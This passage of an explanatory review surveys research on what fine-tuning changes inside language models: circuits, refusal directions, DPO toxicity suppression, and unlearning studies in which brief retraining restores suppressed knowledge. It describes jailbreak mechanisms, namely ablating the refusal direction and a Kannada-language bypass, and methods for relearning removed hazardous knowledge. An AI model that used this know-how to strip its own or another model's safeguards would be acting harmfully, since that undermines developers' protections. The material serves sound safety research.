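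Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The string "bae" then reduces to "a" in two steps, through "bc". A model that goes straight from "bae" to "a" has combined the two steps into a valid shortcut that never appeared in pretraining.

The pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems in five levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, it solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of them. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Early in RL, its successful solutions consisted mostly of single steps. Valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps.

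Zero successes in 1,024 attempts doesn't mean success was impossible, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 1,024 about 90% of the time. The token limit also created much of the difficulty, so with more tokens the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems one rule at a time. RL clearly taught the model to use shortcuts reliably, but this doesn't show that the model was unable to solve the problems before RL.

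Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts as well, but most broke the rules of the grammar. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why GRPO was more selective. Suppose n of G answers are correct, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Ignoring some details of the method, GRPO makes the step more common if

k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n) > 0

If an invalid step appears in one of two correct answers (0.50) and five of six wrong ones (0.83), GRPO discourages the step because it is more common in wrong answers. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers, so it trains the model to copy the invalid step from the correct answer that contains it.

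Pretraining still determined whether useful shortcuts appeared. They rarely appeared when the pretraining data seldom contained consecutive reductions, even if it had as many reductions in total as a more successful model's data. RL could apparently compress sequences of reductions only after the model had been trained on such sequences.

The team repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Supervised examples taught it to remove one gate at a time. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four levels that required shortcuts, with 40 problems per level and up to 16 attempts at each problem. It also correctly used a shortcut that no training problem had required in seven of the nine circuits where this could be tested. The gates had made-up names, so the model couldn't simply recognise familiar formulas.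 But it had probably seen a good deal of logic in pretraining, so this result is weaker evidence for a new ability than the grammar result.

### Does a combination count as a new capability?

The mapping from a string x to g(f(x)) is different from both f and g. If no linear readout could recover g(f(x)) from any layer before fine-tuning, but one can afterwards, the model has gained a capability by Jain and colleagues' definition, even though it already had the capabilities to compute f and g.

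A model that writes out its reasoning may not meet this condition. Once it has written down f(x), it only has to apply g to that text, which it could already do before RL. No layer needs to contain g(f(x)) when the model has just read x. In that case, RL may have taught the model which step to take next rather than a new way of transforming strings. A mapping from a partly solved problem to the correct next step could also be a capability, but showing that it is new would require probing the model before and after RL.

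The grammar shortcuts fit the definition better. To go from "bae" to "a" in one step, the model has to get there without writing "bc" first. It could do this by memorising the shortcut as an extra rule, which would still be a new mapping. Memorised strings can't explain the circuit results, because the variable names changed from problem to problem. The two shortcuts required in training worked in all 42 test circuits that needed them.

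Combination also overlaps with the loose sense of "wrapper", since both have the form g(f(x)). In the counting experiments, g added one to an old answer, while in the string experiments it was a complete second skill. The definition doesn't limit how complicated g can be, so fine-tuning can add a transformation to an old capability and create a new capability at the same time. The claim that fine-tuning *only* adds wrappers therefore means little unless g is simple compared with the capability it acts on.

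Training on combined problems may even teach models the individual functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* used string tasks modelled on those of Yuan and colleagues, and reports that RL on combined problems made models as accurate on the individual functions as direct training on those functions did.

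## Do large language models show the same internal changes?

Large language models show some of the same changes. Chat models reuse much of what their base models learned, and their internal vectors for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones. But the changes seem more spread out than in the toy models, and the evidence that safety training occupies a separate part of the weights is weak.

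### The Llama checks

Jain and colleagues repeated some of their 2024 measurements on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and the chat version of each, treating the base model as the state before safety fine-tuning and the chat model as the state after it. Their prompts imitate the synthetic requests by pairing an operator with an operand, such as "write" with "story" for a safe request and "steal" with "money" for an unsafe one. They wrote about 50 prompts by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and used 100 of these for evaluation.

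Several results matched those from the toy models. In both chat models, the internal vectors for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters. The Llama-2 base model had no such clusters, but the two groups of vectors moved steadily apart as the team shifted its weights towards the chat model's and then beyond them, up to 1.5 times the distance between the two models. From the base model to the chat model, the vectors for unsafe prompts also moved further out of their original space than those for safe prompts, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

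The weight update in Llama-2 pointed mostly in directions that the old weights hardly used, as in the toy models. This result needs a baseline because the first matrices of Llama-2 7B's MLP layers turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so even a random direction would score about 0.79 out of 1 on this measure. In the toy setting, the safety update stood out because ordinary instruction tuning scored lower. Jain and colleagues could not make that comparison for Llama-2 because Meta had not officially released an instruction-tuned version without safety training.

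The main weakness of the Llama checks is that the difference between Llama-2 and its chat version includes everything the model learned after pretraining, such as how to hold a conversation and follow instructions. The clusters are somewhat less affected, since both kinds of prompt are given to a model with the same training. But even a model that had only learned to follow instructions might separate "steal money" from "write story", because the two requests call for very different answers.

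As in the toy models, the clusters provide little evidence about whether the old ability survived. For jailbreaks, Jain and colleagues show individual conversations with the larger Llama-2 70B chat, which refused a plain dangerous request but complied when it was written in Kannada. These examples show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do.

### One circuit in four models

Better evidence for reuse comes from work on circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can do a particular task without most of the rest. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for one in the original Llama-7B. The model had to read sentences such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and complete "Box F contains the". There were seven boxes, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

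Attention layers contain heads, which each gather information separately. To find the heads that mattered, the team ran the model on the real text, replaced the signal along one path with the signal from a scrambled text, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. After dropping heads that contributed little, they had a circuit of 72 heads. They tested it by replacing the output of every other head with its average, leaving the MLP layers unchanged.

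They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
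| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01 in any of the models, so keeping the MLP layers does not by itself explain the match.

The heads also had the same functions after fine-tuning. Some locate the correct object in the text, and others fetch the object from that position. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into the base model, the base model's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. This requires the two models to store the information in compatible ways.

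But in the arithmetic models, a new search for the circuit found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so the models solved the task the same way with more than twice as many heads.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that it adds wrappers. A wrapper changes what happens to a mechanism's finished result, whereas fine-tuning here improved steps inside the mechanism and did not hide anything. Prakash and colleagues also note that they studied one task in three fine-tuned models, and that more tasks and models are needed to learn whether the pattern is typical.

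### Tasks that the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies use tasks the base model already does well, which leaves little for fine-tuning to build. They chose five kinds of math problem on which base models have low accuracy, including sums, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, which are open models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights.

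Their circuits consist of nodes, which are parts of the model such as attention heads, and edges, which are the connections between them. An automatic method scored every edge by its estimated effect on the answer, and the team kept the top 5%. They repeated this at several points during fine-tuning and computed

change rate = average number of changes between neighbouring checkpoints / number in the initial circuit

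In the three tasks that Wang and colleagues highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning rewires the circuit, contrary to the view that it only adds components.

Part of the gap between nodes and edges probably follows from how the method works. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so many edges can change without any node changing. An edge whose score is close to the 5% cut-off can also leave and return several times, adding to the total each time. When Wang and colleagues altered the problems, they found the circuits much more stable than those in a randomly initialised model. This makes pure noise unlikely, but the factor of two to three does not directly measure how much of the mechanism is new.

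The two circuit studies conflict less than they appear to. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-7B tracked objects with nearly five times the accuracy of guessing, whereas the models Wang and colleagues studied did badly. A base model's existing abilities therefore seem to matter for large models, as they did for the letter-counting models, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different models, tasks and methods.

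New skills may rely on existing circuits. Wang and colleagues found that they could approximate the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 by combining the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division.

### Toxic language after preference tuning

Neither study involves a behaviour that developers want to suppress. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at one: toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 blocks. An MLP layer in such a model adds up many fixed vectors v, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input x:

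MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ determines which inputs activate vᵢ, and f is the layer's nonlinear function. The team trained a linear probe that told toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. They then looked for the vectors vᵢ most similar to the probe's direction. Several of these promoted swear words and insults, and subtracting just one of them in the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

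Lee and colleagues then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The score fell to 0.208, with only a small loss in how well the model predicted ordinary text. The weights, including the toxic vectors, had hardly changed, but inputs triggered those vectors less strongly. For example, suppose x · k is 3 for some toxic vector before DPO. If six earlier layers each shift x slightly after training, and each shift lowers the product by 0.5, the product falls to zero. The vector then contributes almost nothing, although k and v are the same as before.

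Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors, which supports the claim that DPO suppressed the ability and did not delete it. This is more persuasive evidence than the similarity of the weights, because short training at a low learning rate would leave the weights similar anyway. But the team describes the change as an offset spread over many layers, so it lacks the second property of a wrapper, being localised.

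A follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that quietening the toxic vectors is only a small part of what DPO does. In several pre-DPO models, it set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the drop must therefore come from the other neurons, which make up over 99.95% of the total. The result does not suggest that DPO removed the toxic vectors.

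### How many directions does refusal need?

Refusal at first seemed to have a much simpler mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, reports that in each chat model tested, one direction in the internal vectors was necessary and sufficient for refusal. When the researchers removed the component along that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

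This resembles the toy models, in which one direction dominated the variance among unsafe requests. Unlike the Llama checks, it also shows that the chat models kept much of their ability to give unsafe answers, since they gave them as soon as the refusal component was missing, without any new training.

The refusal direction seems to be largely a product of fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in four model families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The refusal direction they extracted from a base model differed from the one in its chat version and had little effect when applied to the chat model. The chat model's direction did work in the base model. Base models therefore seem to have some machinery for refusing before fine-tuning, which may mostly teach them when to produce the signal that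 triggers it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's capabilities. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind, including unnecessary ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with other features shaping the style of each refusal.

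*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two more challenges to the simple picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao of *Echo Chamber*) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and a separate one for whether to refuse it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse.

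That last finding conflicts with part of the explanation based on the toy model, in which successful jailbreaks resemble safe requests inside the network. In a large model, a jailbreak can apparently also work later, after the model has detected harm but before it refuses. The toy model's safety training did less to separate detecting harm from refusing, because every unsafe request led to refusal and nothing else did.

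### Facts and features in base and chat models

Du and colleagues also tested what happens to factual knowledge. They gave models true statements and false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied internal vectors from the run on a true statement into the run on a false one. Where this pushed the answer from "false" towards "true", the vector must have carried relevant information. The maps of these locations in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 on seven sets of statements.

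These correlations are slightly inflated because, before computing them, the team sorted the effects into 20 levels and set the lower half to zero, which removes many small differences. Some individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall similarity is hard to dismiss, and it also held for Mistral-7B.

Du and colleagues ran a more demanding test by copying vectors between models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but vectors from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. The later layers of the fine-tuned model can therefore still use the old representations, but fine-tuning has added new ones that the base model cannot use. This resembles the cross-model test that could distinguish a wrapper from a change in task inference, except that it was applied to an ability that fine-tuning was not meant to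 suppress.

Their method needs a specific question, such as where the model stores a fact. A crosscoder searches more broadly. It is a small network that learns one shared dictionary of features for two models, and for every feature it learns one vector per model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives a standard way to score how far feature i belongs to the base model:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(base)‖ / (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(tuned)‖)

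where d is the feature's vector in each model. A score of about 0.5 means that the models share the feature, a score near 1 means that only the base model has it, and a score near 0 means that it is specific to the tuned model.

If fine-tuning only added wrappers, most features should score around 0.5. Early results suggested many chat-only features, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the training method could create them by mistake. The standard method penalises features for being large, which can make a feature look absent from the base model when it is present. For example, a feature with a length of 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model should score 0.1, but scores zero if the penalty shrinks the base vector to zero.

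With a corrected method, the paper still found concepts specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and they were easy to interpret. So chat tuning adds some features as well as reusing old ones. A new feature isn't necessarily a new ability, because a wrapper around existing abilities would also need its own internal signal. A feature for "this request calls for a refusal" could be such a signal.

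### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. This held for ten models and seven algorithms, including DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that over 70% of weights stayed unchanged, and that supervised fine-tuning changes a much larger share.

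Both papers found the changes spread across nearly all the weight matrices and close to full rank within each, so the small number of changed weights is weaker evidence for a small wrapper than it first appears. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. A 3 × 3 matrix with non-zero numbers only on its diagonal has six zeros out of nine entries and still has full rank, so an update can change few weights and affect every direction. Rank also doesn't measure how large the change is in each direction, so neither result rules out an update that has most of its effect through a few directions, as in the toy safety models.

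Some of the sparsity may also come from rounding away small updates. A common 16-bit format for weights cannot record a change smaller than about 0.4% of a weight's value, and RL often uses learning rates below 10⁻⁶. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork* reports that training only the weights that full RL had changed gave nearly the same model, with more than 99.9% of the final weights within 10⁻⁴ of their values under full training. Small steps may explain part of this agreement, because at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a typical optimiser needs roughly 200 steps to move a weight by 10⁻⁴.

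Ponkshe and colleagues asked more directly whether the weights contain a part specific to safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2 7B. They measured the usual difference between a base model and its chat version, and also the update from fine-tuning the base model only on harmless responses and refusals. This only partly solves the problem that Jain and colleagues had with Llama-2, because a base model trained on any answers also learns something about how to answer.

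If the main directions of these updates were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should interact with them differently from other fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the safe models further, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers, and then kept only the part of each change that lay in those directions. Harmful and useful changes overlapped with them to the same degree. Compared with keeping random directions, keeping the top ones made models more harmful after harmful training and more useful after mathematical training, though sometimes only slightly. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, one Llama model scored 3.66 with the top three-quarters of the directions kept and about 3.55 with a random three-quarters.

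Ponkshe and colleagues also trained a model on data of which 20% was harmful, and tried to undo the harm by removing the part of the resulting change that lay along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but performance in mathematics also fell, and faster than when they removed random directions. In a separate comparison, the updates from safety training and harmful training were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar. They conclude that these directions are simply ones in which any training has a large effect.

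These experiments are strong evidence against defences that try to protect safety by isolating part of the weights, but they conflict less with the toy results. The toy safety update was selective because only certain inputs triggered it, whereas these experiments compare the directions of different updates. Two updates could share the same directions and still be triggered by different requests.

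Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping regions inside the model. This can be true even though the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters in Llama, because a test of whether two groups use the same directions can miss a difference in where they lie along them. For example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on the same line as (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), so the two pairs span the same space, but they form separate clusters.

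### Where the analogy could break

Llama-2 7B differs from the toy models most obviously in size, with more than 2,000 times as many parameters. More dimensions should make it easier to add a behaviour without overwriting an old one, so the toy results may understate how well abilities survive in large models. A large model may also represent requests with the same meaning in similar ways, which should help refusal carry over to unfamiliar wording. Ponkshe and colleagues found similar patterns in models of different sizes, but the largest was less than ten times the size of the smallest, and the experiments did not test whether abilities survive fine-tuning. Training a series of larger networks on the same synthetic tasks would be a cleaner test, since only the size would change.

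The effect of overlap between tasks is harder to assess because it could push the result either way. The toy tasks had their own codes, while a large model uses the same knowledge of chemistry to explain cooking and poisons. Overlap protects knowledge that harmless requests also use, because later training keeps exercising it. But overlap also makes it harder to change one task without affecting others, as in the copying models of Bruijns and colleagues. The loss of mathematical performance in the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues is consistent with this. Knowledge that only harmful requests use would not be protected by overlap. Du and colleagues tested facts about cities, numbers and translations, so their results provide little evidence about such knowledge.

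The single null token almost certainly makes refusal look too simple. If every refusal is identical, the last layers need to carry only one piece of information, so it isn't surprising that one direction dominates. The work on 11 kinds of refusal in real models suggests that the toy result captures only what those refusals have in common. Training the toy model on a dozen different refusals, chosen according to the request, would show how much of the simplicity comes from the null token.

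The toy safety models had a single fine-tuning stage of 10,000 steps, while developers put language models through several stages with different methods and data. Longer training gives a suppressed ability more time to decay, as the suppressed grammar rules in Luo and colleagues' study eventually did, so the toy results could overstate how well abilities survive. But 10,000 steps is not short compared with the toy models' pretraining, which was ten times as long, and the later stages of real post-training often use very low learning rates. RL also changes only a small share of the weights, so adding an RL stage may do less damage than its length would suggest.

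Du and colleagues partly tested this by comparing the base model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and one that had gone through every stage. Both versions' maps of factual knowledge matched the base model's about equally well. However, the supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B came from a different training recipe than Meta's instruct model, so the two are not successive stages of one training run. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 would allow a better comparison, because researchers could apply the same probes to one model after supervised training, again after preference tuning, and again after reinforcement learning.

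## Does brief retraining restore suppressed abilities in language models?

A language model usually regains suppressed abilities after brief retraining, and it does so faster than a model that never had them can learn them. The best evidence comes from comparing these two kinds of model, and it covers factual knowledge better than skills. In some recent experiments, however, the old knowledge came back slowly or not at all.

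### Stories with a twist

Jain and colleagues (2023) tested reverse fine-tuning on small language models that write English. The training data, TinyStories-Instruct, consists of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story follows an instruction that can list a summary, a few words to include and features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. The models have 91 million weights, about 30 times as many as the letter-counting models. After 30,000 training steps, they could write several coherent paragraphs as instructed.

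The team then trained the models to stop writing twists, in three ways:

- **Filtering** continues training on the same kind of data but leaves out all stories with a twist.
- **Filtering plus randomisation** also adds a request for a twist to the instructions of stories that have none, which teaches the model to ignore the request.
- **Filtering plus mix and match** replaces requests for another feature, foreshadowing, with requests for a twist, so the model learns to respond with foreshadowing instead.

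Finally, the team retrained each model on stories that all had twists. For comparison, they gave the same training to the never-learned control, whose pretraining included no stories labelled as having a twist. The table shows how often each model wrote a twist when asked, as a percentage, after different numbers of retraining steps. The team fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 to judge the stories, and it was correct on 92% of test stories.

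| Training against twists | Learning rate of that training | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Medium | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering plus randomisation | Medium | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering plus mix and match | Medium | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering | Small | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Filtering plus randomisation | Small | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
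| Filtering plus mix and match | Small | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| Never-learned control | – | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

After 30 steps, a thousandth of the length of pretraining, the six fine-tuned models wrote twists 73% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

These averages overstate the evidence that retraining revives the ability to write twists, because some of the models had never stopped writing them. The paper's appendix describes the rates after fine-tuning as close to zero, but three of the six models still wrote twists in 44% to 69% of their stories before any retraining. High rates are unsurprising for filtering alone, which never penalises a model for writing a twist when asked. The fairest comparison is between the control and the two models trained with randomisation, because all three started at 12%.

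The samples also seem to have been small. Of the 28 percentages in the table, 27 are multiples of one sixteenth after rounding, which suggests that most of them are based on only 16 stories. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n stories is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 16, the standard error is 0.125, so a reported 50% could easily be 25 percentage points too high or too low. If each cell had 16 stories, the randomisation models wrote nine and seven twists after 30 steps, compared with five for the control, and these differences could be due to chance. After 300 steps, the counts were 11 and 13, compared with seven for the control. This is more convincing but still based on very few stories.

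The loss curves are better evidence because they don't depend on a classifier or a handful of generated stories. Jain and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of existing stories with twists. The fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. The control had learned to write children's stories the same way the others had, so its disadvantage probably came from having seen no twists in pretraining.

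The team also used linear probes to test whether the models could still recognise a twist. They averaged the internal vectors at the last ten tokens of a story and trained a separate probe for each feature. At the smaller learning rate, none of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists. The larger rate removed slightly more. The fine-tuned models and the control scored almost the same on probes for foreshadowing, a moral or a bad ending, so the control's low score on twists was not due to generally worse representations.

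Together, the probes and loss curves are good evidence that these models retained much of what they had learned about twists. The probes alone can't show that the ability to write twists survived, because a model might recognise a twist in a finished story without being able to write one.

### Testing on facts that the retraining did not include

Training a large control model that never learned the ability takes a lot of compute. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) largely avoids the need for one by retraining a model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and testing it on others.

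The facts used for retraining have to be independent of the facts tested afterward. For example, the date a treaty was signed gives no information about when an unrelated bridge opened. If retraining a model on the treaty's date restores its ability to give the bridge's date, the bridge's date must already have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger studied machine unlearning, a group of methods for making a trained model forget something. They define complete removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. U has fully removed the answer if

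I(U(θ); Y) = 0

For example, a model might be trained to unlearn that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If unlearning has worked, the weights should be no different from those the model would have had if the answer were 1949, apart from random variation in training. Comparing the two directly isn't practical for a large model, so researchers estimate the difference by checking whether retraining can bring the answers back.

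They used four sets of questions: the years of 20th-century events, general knowledge from the MMLU benchmark, a filtered version of WMDP (a benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous technologies), and randomly generated birthdays. Llama 3 8B had learned the first three kinds of fact in pretraining, and the team taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. For each set, they applied unlearning to all the facts, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157.

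The team tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the error on facts to be forgotten and keeps it low on facts to be retained. RMU disturbs the model's internal vectors for the unwanted material. The third method trains the model on wrong answers, much like the attempt to remove letter counting by training on the wrong letter. The team used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the results would not depend on a single format.

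Their measure of success is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are on the 157 test questions. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Each test used two splits of the facts, so each accuracy has a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points.

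The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. With four possible answers, a model that knew nothing would score 25%. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from 25% to 80%. So even with this correction, most of the knowledge came back.

More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the set of historical years until accuracy on the material to be retained had dropped to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the supposedly forgotten years.

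### A suppression built on purpose

To check that their test can find hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays and keep the others. The unlearned birthdays must still have been stored in the first half, because unlearning could not change those layers.

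Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on those to be retained. Retraining on some of the birthdays to be forgotten quickly raised accuracy on the other birthdays in that group to 83%. This set-up is about as close as one can get to a handmade wrapper in a large model, since later layers suppress a result that earlier layers still support. The experiment shows that retraining can undo such a change even when the model has learned to suppress only some birthdays, but it does not show that ordinary unlearning works by this mechanism.

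Birthdays learned and then unlearned in the ordinary way behaved differently from pretrained facts. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, close to what guessing would give if the original model was nearly perfect, but it was still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suggest that fine-tuning may have added the birthdays in a superficial way that is easy to reverse, and cite the wrapper results in support. If so, fine-tuning can delete knowledge, but perhaps mainly knowledge that fine-tuning added. Deeb and Roger tested this on only one dataset.

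The low recovery could also be a failure of the test. If a method hid every birthday in a different part of the network, uncovering some of them would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, although a high one is good evidence that it survived.

This method is also hard to apply to skills, because it requires splitting what the model learned into independent groups. One can do this with historical dates, but not with coding, where practising one part improves the others. Counting letters and writing twists are also skills.

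### Which retraining data brings knowledge back?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered more of the forgotten material when retrained on text with a similar sentence structure than when retrained on text about the same topic. This held for three unlearning methods and two ways of retraining.

One explanation is that unlearning ties the suppression partly to the form of a request, so training the model to answer requests of that form weakens the suppression. Suppression in the synthetic models also depended on the form of a request, since changing the form could bring back an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed, without retraining.

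*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also found that LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, restored forgotten knowledge faster and more effectively than retraining all the weights. So a change restricted to a few directions can be enough to undo the suppression. LoRA's advantage could arise because the suppression is itself a simple change, or because LoRA runs often use different training settings.

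### The same answers from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025; not the Lee of the toxicity study) tested whether better unlearning could solve this problem in the ideal case, where a model's answers are indistinguishable from those of a model that never learned the material. The study used two skills, reading Korean and doing multiplication and division, and created models that lacked them by leaving the relevant material out of pretraining.

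In the language experiment, the "reference" model has 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The "oracle" model has the same design but learned only from the English text. In the arithmetic experiment, both models learned addition and subtraction, but only the reference model learned multiplication and division.

The team then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle on both the wanted and the unwanted material. To do this, they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token i:

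D = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

P is the oracle's probability and Q is the imitator's. If the oracle gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the imitator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.51. D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it fell almost to zero in both experiments.

As a control, the team trained a network with random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way. The oracle, the former reference model and the new network then behaved almost identically. When the team trained all three on the missing skill for up to 500 steps, the former reference model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. This pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

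This is the clearest evidence that brief retraining can reveal something that outputs do not show. All three models had already learned English or simple arithmetic, so those general skills can't explain the difference. The reference model's advantage must have come from what seeing Korean or practising multiplication had left in its weights. It may have kept only part of the skill, since that could also speed up relearning.

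The experiment also helps explain why training on wrong answers did so little to remove letter counting, since that method was also based only on outputs.

### Moving the behaviour into a new network

Distillation means training one network to imitate another. The randomly initialized network that imitated the oracle received none of the old weights, so it could not inherit a hidden skill. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a practical version without an oracle, in which they applied an ordinary unlearning method to the reference model and then distilled the result into a new network.

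The new networks, distilled from the unlearned models, relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never learned them. Resistance to relearning depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones before distillation. Another method, which trains the model towards maximum uncertainty on unwanted material, left it with 80% and 1.3%, and the network distilled from that model resisted relearning better.

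Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. When α is zero, the weights don't change. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.5, a weight of 2 becomes 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.83.

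The unwanted skill returned more slowly as α increased, and for Korean the relation was roughly linear. The distillation step brought most models back to at least 95% of their performance on the wanted material, so general damage to the network doesn't fully explain the slower return. Relearning slowed as less of the old weights remained, which supports the view that those weights carried the hidden ability.

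At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much computation as training from scratch. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model that the team had not pretrained, UNDO also slowed the return of knowledge related to dangerous technologies. But performance on general questions dropped by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between slowing relearning and preserving general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this weaker result to too little training in the repair stage, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

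### A large model that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained control models that had never learned the knowledge being tested, on a much larger scale. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data, and for others they first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats.

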